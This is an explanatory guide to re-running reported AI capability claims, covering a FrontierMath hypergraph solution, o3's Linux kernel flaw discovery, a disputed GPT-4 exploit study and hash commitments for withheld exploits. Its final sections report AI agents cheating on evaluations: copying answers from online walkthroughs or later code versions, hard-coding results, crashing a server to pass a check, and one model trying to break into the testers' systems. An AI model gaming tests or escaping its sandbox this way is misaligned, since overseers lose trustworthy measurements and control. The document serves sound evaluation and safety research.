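# Reproducing a reported AI capability from its prompts, scaffold and transcripts

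## What it means to re-run a reported capability

In a re-run, someone tries to get an AI model to repeat something that another person or group, the *claimant*, has reported it doing. Re-runs matter most when the claimant is outside the team responsible for the model and few people thought the model could do what was reported, such as settling an open question in mathematics or finding a serious flaw in widely used software. A re-run resembles repeating a laboratory experiment, but a language model gives different answers to the same question, and what it can do depends on how people prompt it, the software around it and how many tries it gets. The company that serves the model may also change it or switch it off before anyone has checked the report. An attempt counts as a re-run even if it follows the original setup only loosely, so a good part of the work is describing how closely it did.

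### The hypergraph problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, maintains a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of mathematical problems that professionals have tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath*, the launch post, presented 14 of them. Each problem has a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knew a solution when Epoch wrote the program.

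Will Brian, a mathematician at UNC Charlotte, contributed a problem about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some subsets of it, called edges. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in some edge and, for any selection of edges, at most n points lie in exactly one of the selected edges. Brian and his coauthor Paul Larson had a lower bound for H(n), the sequence defined by k₁ = 1 and kₙ = ⌊n/2⌋ + k₍⌊n/2⌋₎ + k₍⌊(n+1)/2⌋₎, where the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 15 it gives 43. The task was to beat this sequence by some constant factor, from n = 15 at the latest, with a Python function that builds the hypergraph for any n. Brian estimated that five to ten mathematicians had made a serious attempt, and guessed that an expert would need one to three months.

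Epoch AI had pre-release access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and tried it on the open problems. The model solved none of them, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On one problem it made some new observations, but the problem's author had foreseen observations of that kind and thought them relatively uninteresting.

In March 2026, two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution to the hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it. He wrote that he had wondered whether such an approach might work, "but it seemed hard to work out". Epoch AI's web page for the problem, *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, links to the full conversation and to the write-up the model produced at the end.

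Epoch finished its own general testing software only after this, and used it to run several models on the problem four times each. GPT-5.4 at "xhigh", its highest effort setting, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded twice, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded once. To find the first model able to solve the problem, Epoch also tested the earlier models GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each failed all four times. Gemini 3 Pro would have been worth testing too, but Google had already withdrawn it.

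In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI announced the result and wrote that it had "replicated this elicitation", but the models it named were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. The original claim was about GPT-5.4 Pro, which is a different product from GPT-5.4, and Epoch reported no runs of GPT-5.4 Pro in its own software. A table in an archived copy of Epoch's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* marks the problem "Solved" for GPT-5.4 Pro, but it doesn't indicate whose run earned the entry, and Barreto and Price's success would be enough to explain it. The re-runs also required less than the original had delivered. Epoch checked that the models could produce a working construction, but not whether they could then write a self-contained proof.

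Neither gap gives much reason to doubt Barreto and Price. A closely related model succeeded in half its runs, which makes their report easy to believe, and the Epoch AI announcement credits a third person, Geby Jaff, with getting a solution shortly after them. But it is still unknown how often GPT-5.4 Pro solves the problem.

### The parts of a run

The *model* is the trained network. A provider may sell several models under similar names, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. It may also offer a *snapshot*, a dated version that it says will not change. The *prompt* is the text that the model receives. Epoch's prompt for the hypergraph problem defines H(n), gives the known bound and specifies the answer format. A *run* is one attempt at the task, from the first prompt to the final output. The *transcript* of a run contains the prompts, the model's outputs, its calls to tools such as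 a code interpreter, and what the tools returned.

Epoch's testing software is a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. Many people call this a "harness". *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, uses that word for code that calls publicly available models. The elaborate scaffold that Adamczewski and Bloom built for another set of open problems, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, lets the model run commands, edit files, delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and see how much time and money it has left. It stops after 72 hours of working time or $300.

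Programs, including scaffolds, call a model at an *endpoint*, the address where the provider serves it to paying users through its programming interface (API), while most people use a chat website or app. The model may behave differently by these two routes, and testers cannot always choose between them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch evaluated GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because API calls kept timing out in its scaffold. Epoch had results by both routes for an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on 48 very hard problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a score of six problems for each route, but they were not the same six, and together the two runs solved eight. One run by each route is not enough to tell whether the difference came from the route or from chance.

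*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do through the choice of prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts. When Epoch AI launched its benchmark, it admitted that nobody knew how best to do this for open problems. It had started by typing simple prompts into the web apps of two earlier models. These sometimes fixated on brute optimisation where the problem probably needed an idea, and sometimes identified the problem as open and stopped working on it. A better prompt, a longer conversation or a lucky run can each turn such a failure into a success, and a reader can look in the transcript for which one did.

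Scientists use the established terms for repeating a result inconsistently. Metrologists use *repeatability* for measurements repeated by the same operator with the same equipment, under constant conditions and within a short time. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each gather their own data. Under the computing society ACM's definitions, a different team reproduces a result with the original team's materials and replicates it with materials developed independently. ACM used the two words the other way round until *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Epoch's runs were an attempt at replication under both the ACM and National Academies definitions.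 The two differ on a re-run with the claimant's exact prompt and code on the same model. ACM would call a success reproduction, but under the National Academies' definition it is replication, because the model generates fresh output every time.

### Safety arguments that rest on inability

A developer deciding whether to release a model may argue that the model is safe because it cannot do some dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without expert help. The argument is attractive because, if the model lacks the ability, its users' intentions and the strength of its safeguards hardly matter. But the evidence for inability consists of failed attempts, and an attempt can fail because of the prompt, the scaffold or the tester's lack of patience, as well as the model's limits. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the developer must also assume that the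 testers tried at least as hard, and as cleverly, as anyone who will use the model later.

The hypergraph episode is a harmless example of that premise failing. Competent testers with early access recorded zero solutions, and then two people using a chat window got one. If the task had been dangerous, that one genuine success would have been enough to remove the main support for a safety argument based on Epoch's zero, and repeated later failures by other people would not fully restore it.

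A mistaken report could lead a developer to restrict a useful model, or a regulator to act, over a result that came from a human expert's hints or a faulty check. The people best placed to judge the report are seldom neutral, since the claimant would like it to be true and the developer may have a release that depends on its being false. This is a good reason for somebody else to do the re-run.

The evidence needed from a re-run depends on the developer's safety argument. A single success refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task at all. But if the claim is that the model gives no meaningful help to a novice, a success guided by an expert may not refute it.

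### Checking the answer and reproducing the ability

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had solved a small mystery in cryptography. The widely used US standard for elliptic-curve signatures includes curves that depend on "seed" numbers, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had derived them from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the answer as "It's just timestamps".

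Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had announced a bounty for the answer three years before. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how he checked it by writing his own program. The program starts a standard random number generator from the computer's clock, takes its output 20 bytes at a time, tries each block as a seed, and discards any that does not give a valid curve. With the clock at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd block is the seed of P-256, one of the curves in the standard. Valsorda's output matches ten published seeds in this way. A wrong procedure would not match even one 20-byte seed by accident, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the answer. The procedure also yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones.

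Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, without mentioning the theory of the joke phrase, and got the answer in under 30 minutes. Valsorda's program can't confirm this account, because it would print the same seeds even if the search had taken a year or an engineer had suggested looking at the clock. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic by name and does not mention Claude. Testing the speed and the absence of help would require putting the question to the same model again, but outsiders have no access to the internal version. A public model would be a poor substitute, because it could now find the answer on the web.

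The hypergraph solution has been through an even stricter check of its output. Epoch's verifier runs a submitted algorithm on selected values of n, which gives strong evidence that the algorithm works in general but doesn't prove it. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* proves that H(n) is at least 26/25 times kₙ for every n from 15 upwards, which is what the problem asked for. It is a public repository of about 6,300 lines for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and it starts from the informal proof that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote for Barreto and Price. The certainty of the theorem doesn't depend on whether the model or Barreto and Price came up with the solution.

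A mathematician who wants to use a theorem needs to know that it is correct, but not where it came from. The same is true of a software company that has to fix a real flaw someone has reported. Checking the output first also makes sense for everyone else, because it usually takes little effort and there is no need for a re-run if the answer is wrong. But a correct answer is evidence about the model only to the extent that the record shows the model produced it.

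### Four kinds of claim

The statement "the model solved an open problem" often combines several claims, and a re-run can settle one of them without settling the others.

An *existence claim* holds that the model can do the task at least sometimes. One genuine success establishes it. Because a real ability may show up only rarely, failed re-runs count against the claim only to the extent that they would probably have succeeded if it were true. Epoch AI reported that when it gave GPT-5.4 ten additional runs on its 48 very hard problems, the model solved one that no model had solved before, but in only one of the ten runs. A tester who stopped after one run would most likely have concluded that the model couldn't solve that problem.

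A *rate claim* holds that the model succeeds in a stated share of runs, so checking it requires the failures as well as the successes. Announcements usually leave the failures out. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", and add that the number of attempts and the computing cost often go unstated. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* draws a similar contrast between the best-known AI results in mathematics, which it calls an "existence proof", and a fixed list of problems, which supplies something of a denominator. That denominator counts problems, whereas Epoch's two successes in four on the hypergraph problem are a rate over repeated runs at one problem. So few runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Nobody can test a reported success rate unless the report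 specifies what the rate is taken over, such as a set of problems or repeated runs at one problem.

A *comparison claim* is a claim that one model does better than another, or was the first able to do the task. The models have to be run under the same conditions, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in scaffold and budget. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with one attempt at each and the same spending limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Epoch's search for the first model able to solve the hypergraph problem also used a single scaffold, but its evidence that older models can't solve it is thin, since a model that solves the problem in one run out of four will still fail four times in a row about a third of the time.

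An *autonomy claim* holds that the model did the work without human help. A reader who commented on Epoch's announcement of the hypergraph result suggested that Barreto and Price might have steered the model to the right answer, knowingly or not. The reader compared it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Epoch's scaffold runs are fairly good evidence that GPT-5.4 didn't need such steering, because they used a fixed prompt and some software in place of a mathematician at the keyboard. They cannot show how much the two men contributed to the original conversation. Before there were any solutions, Epoch had warned that it would have to assess the division of labour behind any joint solution, and that the model's share of the conceptual work was what counted.

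The surest way to establish autonomy is for someone other than the claimant to run the system. In the first round of the First Proof project, participants ran their own systems, and the organisers list autonomy as "Not verified". For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran each team's code themselves on fresh cloud machines. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten problems, with no further human interaction. They rate autonomy in that round as "Near-guaranteed". They also planned an informal round in which members of the public would run systems of their own choice. For that round, where they could not control the runs in this way, they asked for a complete transcript specifying every human contribution and a record of the tokens used or money spent.

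## Stating the claim and obtaining the prompts, code and run records

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that OpenAI's model o3 had found a new flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2025-37899, is in ksmbd, a component that shares files over a network. It is a "use-after-free", meaning the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it.

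"o3 finds a flaw in the Linux kernel" is a fair headline, but nobody could re-run it. Should the tester give o3 the whole kernel or one file? May the prompt mention the kind of flaw? After how many failures should the tester stop? A testable claim specifies the model, the task, the help the model had, what counts as success and the number of runs. Heelan disclosed enough to write two such claims:

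- Given about 3,300 lines of ksmbd code that contain a flaw Heelan had already found by hand (CVE-2025-37778), and a prompt that asks for use-after-free flaws, o3 without tools correctly reports that flaw in 8 of 100 runs.
- Given about 12,000 lines of ksmbd code and similar instructions, o3 without tools correctly reports CVE-2025-37899, which Heelan did not know about, in at least one of 100 runs.

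The headline claim is that the model found the new flaw at least once. The report also makes a claim about how often the model finds the known flaw.

It is easy to leave out help the model received when stating the claim. Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated flaw-finding system, so he chose the code by a rule that a program could follow: take the code that handles one type of request, add the functions it calls, then the functions those call, and stop at the third level. But he chose the third level because it was deep enough to include everything needed to understand the flaw, and a system searching for unknown flaws couldn't know where to stop. With the 12,000 lines, which cover every type of request, o3 reported the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. A tester who left the size of the input out of the claim could get either result and think it settled whether the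 claim was true.

The definition of success needs the same care. Heelan counted written reports and didn't require a program that triggers the flaw. Some of o3's reports on the known flaw proposed an inadequate repair, a mistake Heelan had made himself, so a tester who required a sound repair would count fewer than eight successes. The model also didn't identify which of its reports were correct. Heelan noticed the new flaw while reading through the output, which he said had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. In a reply to a reader, he compared the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software random inputs and a separate check detects crashes. On that view, o3 only has to produce a correct report somewhere in its output, so a claim that it can find flaws without an expert reader would need a different experiment.

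Claims also change as people pass them on. Simon Willison, in a blog entry also titled *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, wrote that o3 found "the brand new one in just 1 out of the 100 runs". Heelan's post gives that figure for the known flaw in the larger input, and never states how many runs reported the new flaw. One run for each flaw would fit his ratio of 1 to 50, but that is a guess. Willison applied the figure to the wrong flaw even though he wrote the tool Heelan used and was better placed than most to summarise the experiment. The tester should write the claim from the original account and, if possible, ask the claimant to confirm the wording before testing starts.

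A long report may need several sentences of this kind. *Reproducing ICML 2026* is Hugging Face's guide to a public effort to re-run papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers told participants to identify a paper's claims first and then reproduce them one by one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, judged each claim separately. A full reproduction or refutation earned two points, and a small-scale reproduction earned one.

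### What to request

Once the sentence is agreed, the tester can ask for the materials, preferably all at once and soon after the announcement, because people tidy up their files and providers withdraw models.

| Material | Why the tester needs it |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions) and user prompts, word for word | A paraphrase can drop a hint, such as the kind of flaw to look for. |
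| Tool definitions: the names, descriptions and options the model received | Tools set the limits of what the model can do. With web search, it may be able to look up the answer. |
| Scaffold code at a fixed version, with the versions of the libraries it uses | Developers go on editing code after an announcement, and a newer library can break it or alter its behaviour. |
| Container (a packaged copy of the software environment) and all input files | The model has to face the same task. A later copy of a program may no longer contain the flaw. |
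| Model name, snapshot, endpoint and settings, such as temperature (which controls randomness) and effort level | One name can cover several versions, and a higher effort setting can turn failure into success. |
| Dates of the runs | They show which version the provider was serving, and what the model could have found on the web at the time. |
| Records of all runs, including failures and trial runs | Without the failures there is no success rate. The transcripts also show where the successful idea came from. |
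| Scoring rule, and the score of each run | Two people can count the same output differently. |
| Human interventions: hints, restarts, and choices between outputs | They decide whether the model did the work alone. |
| Cost, tokens and working time, for the whole effort | A re-run on a tenth of the budget is a weaker test. |

Claimants most often misunderstand the request for all runs. They may send only the successful transcript because they regard the earlier attempts as preparation. But if someone rewrote the prompt 20 times while watching the results, the final wording contains some of what they learned, and a tester who receives only that wording can't tell how much trial and error produced it. Reporting only the cost of the successful run can mislead testers too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports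 that the run that found one old flaw cost under $50. It also reports that this was one of a thousand runs costing just under $20,000 in total, so a tester who budgeted $50 would almost certainly find nothing.

Some claims need a shorter list. An existence claim does not need a full set of failed runs, although they help the tester decide how many runs to pay for. A claim of autonomy depends heavily on the record of human interventions and hardly at all on the cost.

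### How complete Heelan's materials are

Heelan's experiment does well against this list. He put the system prompt and the other instructions in a public repository, published the code he gave to o3 as a single file, and printed the command that sends it all to the model. There are no tool definitions because o3 had no tools, and the scaffold was little more than a loop that repeated the command 100 times and saved the results. He described the whole system prompt as the equivalent of "saying a prayer", and acknowledged that he had urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm without testing whether this helped.

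Even so, a tester cannot get the exact file of code that o3 analysed, because Heelan deleted it between running the experiment and writing about it. He generated the file again and believed that the new version was "effectively identical" to the old one, but he did not repeat the experiment with it. He is probably right. However, the choice of what goes into the file matters, since the success rate dropped from 8% to 1% when he supplied more code, and nobody can now compare the two versions.

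The published results also don't sum to the number of runs. Heelan ran the smaller test 100 times and reported 8 correct findings, 66 runs in which o3 concluded there was no flaw, and 28 false positives, for a total of 102. He called the 28 "reports" rather than runs, so perhaps a couple of runs contained more than one report. That wouldn't affect the 8 in 100, but it would slightly change the share of runs with a false positive. A list of the results of each run would resolve this.

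The printed command doesn't name a model or any settings, so anyone who ran it unchanged would get their installation's default model. It also comes from the smaller test, while the new flaw turned up in the larger one. For the known flaw, Heelan linked to one sample report from o3 and one from Claude Sonnet 3.7, so someone who wanted to check his scoring would need the other reports. Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found that flaw in 3 of 100 runs.

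These gaps cast little doubt on the discovery, since the flaw has a catalogue number and a published fix, and the post includes o3's own report of it. But they make a failed re-run harder to interpret. If a tester ran o3 a hundred times on the regenerated code and got only two correct reports of the known flaw, the cause could be chance, a difference in the file, a setting or a change in the model. Each missing item adds an explanation that the tester can't rule out. Using a newer model instead of o3 could also make a successful re-run misleading, because the newer model may have learned the answer from Heelan's post.

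### A claim with the prompt and code withheld

A similar claim had appeared a year earlier with much less supporting material. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could exploit 87% of a set of 15 "one-day" flaws, which are publicly known but not yet patched on some systems. Nine other models and two standard scanning programs exploited none.

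The 87% means that GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five tries. Its success rate over individual runs was 40%. GPT-4 also had the catalogue's description of each flaw, and when the team removed the descriptions, the figure fell to 7%, or one flaw. The full claim is therefore that GPT-4, given a description of the flaw, a browser, web search, a terminal and a code interpreter, exploits 13 of these 15 flaws at least once in five tries, on test copies of the software, as judged by the researchers. Fang and colleagues disclosed all these conditions, but their abstract gives the 87% without mentioning the five tries.

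"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" describes its scaffold in general terms. The scaffold had 91 lines of code and followed a published design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The prompt was 1,056 tokens long and encouraged the model to be creative and not give up. The researchers did not publish the code or the prompt. They had told OpenAI about the results before publication, and OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts. They offered to supply the prompts on request, and argued that withholding such details for ethical reasons was common practice in the field.

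Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, objected that nobody could check the central claim without the prompts, the code or the model's outputs. He focused on the scaffold's web search tool, and found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long and all linked from the flaws' entries in the US government's vulnerability database. If GPT-4 had used those pages, it had retrieved and adapted existing attacks, which Rohlf considered useful automation but not evidence of a new hacking ability. He also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied.

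Rohlf did not show that the agent had copied anything. His own trial covered one flaw, without the original prompt or tools, so it is very weak evidence against the 87%. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have remembered them, but the agent could still have found exploits through web search. The test without descriptions doesn't rule this out either, because a description helps the agent search as well as reason. The transcripts would have shown which pages the agent opened. Without them, a re-run with web search switched off would have been a good test. Five tries at each flaw would have cost about $264 at the reported average of $3.52 a run, but the prompt and code needed for the re-run were missing.

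The missing code also makes the failures hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 failed on one flaw because the detailed description was in Chinese. Rohlf gave GPT-4 the same text by hand and got a detailed explanation of the flaw, so something else in the scaffold may have caused the failure.

Rohlf also disputed the ethical argument. The flaws were public, and he argued that people should assume attackers already had similar tools and that secrecy mostly kept information from defenders. His case was strong for flaws with published exploits. It is less clear for the prompt, which could be reused on other targets, though a competent person could have written a substitute for a prompt of this length. The offer to share on request was a reasonable compromise, but outside readers learn nothing from it unless someone accepts it and publishes what happened.

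AI systems have since far exceeded the ability in dispute. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. That later result doesn't show that Fang and colleagues were right about GPT-4.

### How often shared materials are enough

Even when researchers publish their code, it often doesn't run. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team tried to run all 18 studies and got five to work. They repeated experiments from each of the five up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500, and checked whether the published figures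 fell inside the range that contained 95% of their own results. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. Most of the figures tested fell inside that range for two of the studies, but not for the other three.

The worst mismatch was in a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but the re-runs gave between 46% and 55%. The study did not specify which snapshot of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it could come from a different snapshot as easily as from a mistake in the original work.

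Most of the figures in a study of flaw detection in C and C++ programs counted as reproduced. But one of them, the share of the model's alarms that were correct, ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 repetitions of the same test, so agreement with the published 75% is weak evidence for that figure.

The obstacles that Angermeir and colleagues met largely match the items in the checklist. Ten of the 18 sets of code did not specify the model's snapshot. Six were missing files, and six had problems with library versions. At least four could not be repaired because they depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. ACM's badge for reusable materials was a poor guide, because about half of the articles that had received it no longer met its requirements a year later.

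The team did not contact the original authors, to avoid being influenced by them, so their zero out of five shows what an outsider can do with the public files alone. Somebody checking a single important claim should write to the claimant, who may still have the missing script, and then disclose any help they received.

Older AI research appears more reproducible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* covers 30 highly cited studies, eight of which needed data or hardware that the team could not obtain. The team at least partly reproduced half of the remaining 22, and 86% of those that had shared both code and data. Part of the difference comes from counting partial successes, which would bring Angermeir and colleagues' result to two out of five.

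Two much larger efforts tested papers from ICML 2026. SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, started with the 168 papers that the conference had selected for talks from 23,918 submissions. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed re-runs of 105 papers and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. The median paper scored 28% to 30%. The median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or did not have the hardware for, so SAI's limited resources explain a good part of the low score. SAI estimated that a complete re-run would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

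Abubakar Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a broader and rougher effort at Hugging Face, in which 1,221 participants used AI coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and marked 266 papers, about 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and review showed that some of the refutations were wrong. Since teams working from the same paper can disagree this often, one failed re-run is weak grounds for calling a claimant mistaken, though most of these papers probably have little in common with a report that a model broke into something or proved a theorem.

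### When the material is dangerous

Some claimants have better reasons for secrecy than Fang and colleagues had. When Carlini and colleagues published their post on 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Publishing the transcripts would have given working attacks to anyone who read them. A claimant in this position still has several options, some of which let an outsider conclude more than others.

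One option is to share the full materials with a few named people under an agreement about storage and publication. For this to count as public evidence, the agreement has to let them publish their verdict without the claimant's approval, even if it is unfavourable, along with any differences between their setup and the original.

Another option is to have a trusted third party do the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to Mythos Preview while the public did not. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, carried on the trade site OODA Loop, the institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. The institute used its own series of tests, so its result supports the general claim that the model is good at this kind of work but doesn't confirm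 any particular flaw reported in Anthropic's post. Readers of such an evaluation should check whether the third party repeated the claimant's task or set a different one.

The claimant can also publish a stand-in, a task of the same kind whose details are safe to release. Carlini and colleagues could not discuss some of their flaws, so they used ones that maintainers had already patched. The risk is that the model already knows the attack, and they report in a footnote that on a few known Linux flaws it referred to walkthroughs other people had published. Rohlf raised the same problem about GPT-4, except that the concern there was web search rather than memory. A better stand-in is a flaw that became public after the model's training data ended, tested without internet access, or one that the testers planted themselves. If the model fails on the stand-in, the original claim may still be true,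 because flaws differ in difficulty.

Lastly, a claimant can commit to a document now and reveal it later. Carlini and colleagues did this with 15 documents, some describing flaws and others containing exploits, by publishing a hash of each. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, in this case 56 characters long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. For SHA-3, the function Anthropic used, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to construct two files with the same string. The document therefore stays secret, and Anthropic can't replace it with a better one afterwards. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the document is short or predictable, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched, but adding random text to the file before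 hashing it prevents this.

A matching hash proves that the claimant had exactly this file by the time the hash became public. Ideally, someone else has kept a dated copy of the page, because claimants can edit their own websites. Until the file is published, the hash proves almost nothing. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the files "could be empty". Even after publication, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, which somebody has to check separately, or that a model found it, since a report by a human expert could be hashed in the same way. It also doesn't show how many runs failed or what hints the prompt contained.

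A claimant who wanted to help a future re-run could hash an archive of the prompts, the scaffold, the input files and every transcript, with a list of all the runs, as well as the final report. Removing the failed runs from the archive later would then change its hash. Heelan could also have settled the doubt about his deleted file if he had hashed it before the experiment, because a regenerated file with the same hash would have been the same file.

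The value of a commitment also depends on the claimant keeping it. Someone could publish a hundred hashes and reveal only the documents that turned out well. To guard against this, Carlini and colleagues promised to release every document behind the hashes in their post within 135 days of Anthropic reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. A copy of the post from 17 July 2026 had not replaced any of the 15 hashes with a link to a document. This did not yet break the promise. The deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August, and outsiders can't work out the other deadlines because the list of hashes gives no reporting dates. Anyone relying on those 15 documents as evidence should check the current version of the post and hash any files it links to.

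## What the original transcript can show

A tester who has the transcript should read it before paying for new runs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. They don't measure this, but reading can be much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues' thousand-run search for one old flaw would be expensive to repeat, while reading the transcript of the successful run takes only someone's time.

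Reading the transcript can also make a re-run unnecessary. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published part of a transcript in which GPT-5 had to break into a practice system and recover a secret string. The model instead downloaded other people's walkthroughs of the exercise, searched them for text in the right format and submitted what it found. This success is not evidence for or against hacking ability, so a claim that rested on this run would be unsupported.

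### What to look for, in order

A reader can start with everything the model received before its first action. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the instructions come from the task, the scaffold and the provider, so piecing them together can take some work. Without the full instructions, a reader can't tell whether an action broke the rules. The prompt may even contain answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Only after paying for the runs did they discover that the official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark had real test examples in its prompt, and they had to discard the results.

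The transcript also shows the messages that a human wrote during the run. Anyone who shares the Clever Hans suspicion about Barreto and Price can open their conversation from Epoch AI's page, find where the winning construction first appears and check whether either man had already hinted at it. A message such as "try combining two smaller examples" might contain the main idea, unlike "continue", which adds nothing to the mathematics.

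The next step is to list what the model looked up. Reading a programming manual is ordinary work, but searching for the name of the exercise is suspicious. In one of CAISI's tests, OpenAI's o3 had to repair an old version of a program, and it downloaded the latest version, which already contained the repair.

The tester should also search for the answer in the files the model could access and on the web, as they stood on the day of the run. CAISI found that it had accidentally left a secret string in a configuration file, and that agents had discovered it. If the model could have opened the answer but didn't, the success may still be genuine. The model could also have learned the answer in training, which would not show up in the tool calls. The best check is to compare the date the answer became public with the model's training data cutoff.

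Finally, the transcript can show whether a tool result confirms the success. "All tests pass" in the model's closing message is only a claim until the reader finds the test output. Even then, the test may have measured the wrong thing. On another CAISI benchmark, agents had to attack a server through a particular known flaw, and a program checked whether the attack had the required effect. GPT-4o passed the check without using the flaw, by overloading the server until it went offline.

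### How often a success is a shortcut

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. An AI tool then searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, and the team checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. In several others, agents given scientific programming tasks had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

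CAISI also used an AI tool to search its old transcripts, and people confirmed each successful shortcut. On 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a solution online, and o3 did so once. The tool found no such cases among the other models. On 498 software repair tasks, which five models each attempted once, o3 copied from a later version twice and o4-mini passed the tests five times without a proper repair. That makes seven known shortcuts in about 2,500 runs, although the tool may have missed some.

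Shortcuts can be rare across all runs but common among reported ones, because people tend to report successes rather than typical runs. Suppose that in 1,000 runs a model solves a problem properly once and reaches the answer by a shortcut three times. Shortcuts then account for only 0.3% of runs but three of the four successes. The more surprising a reported success is, the more seriously a reader should consider that it came from a shortcut.

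Attempts are much more common than successful shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests on five recent models, with 475 runs for each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat, which it defines as taking a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figure for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, because people review the transcripts by hand. It also describes a case close to an accidental negative control, in which a setup mistake made one task impossible and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

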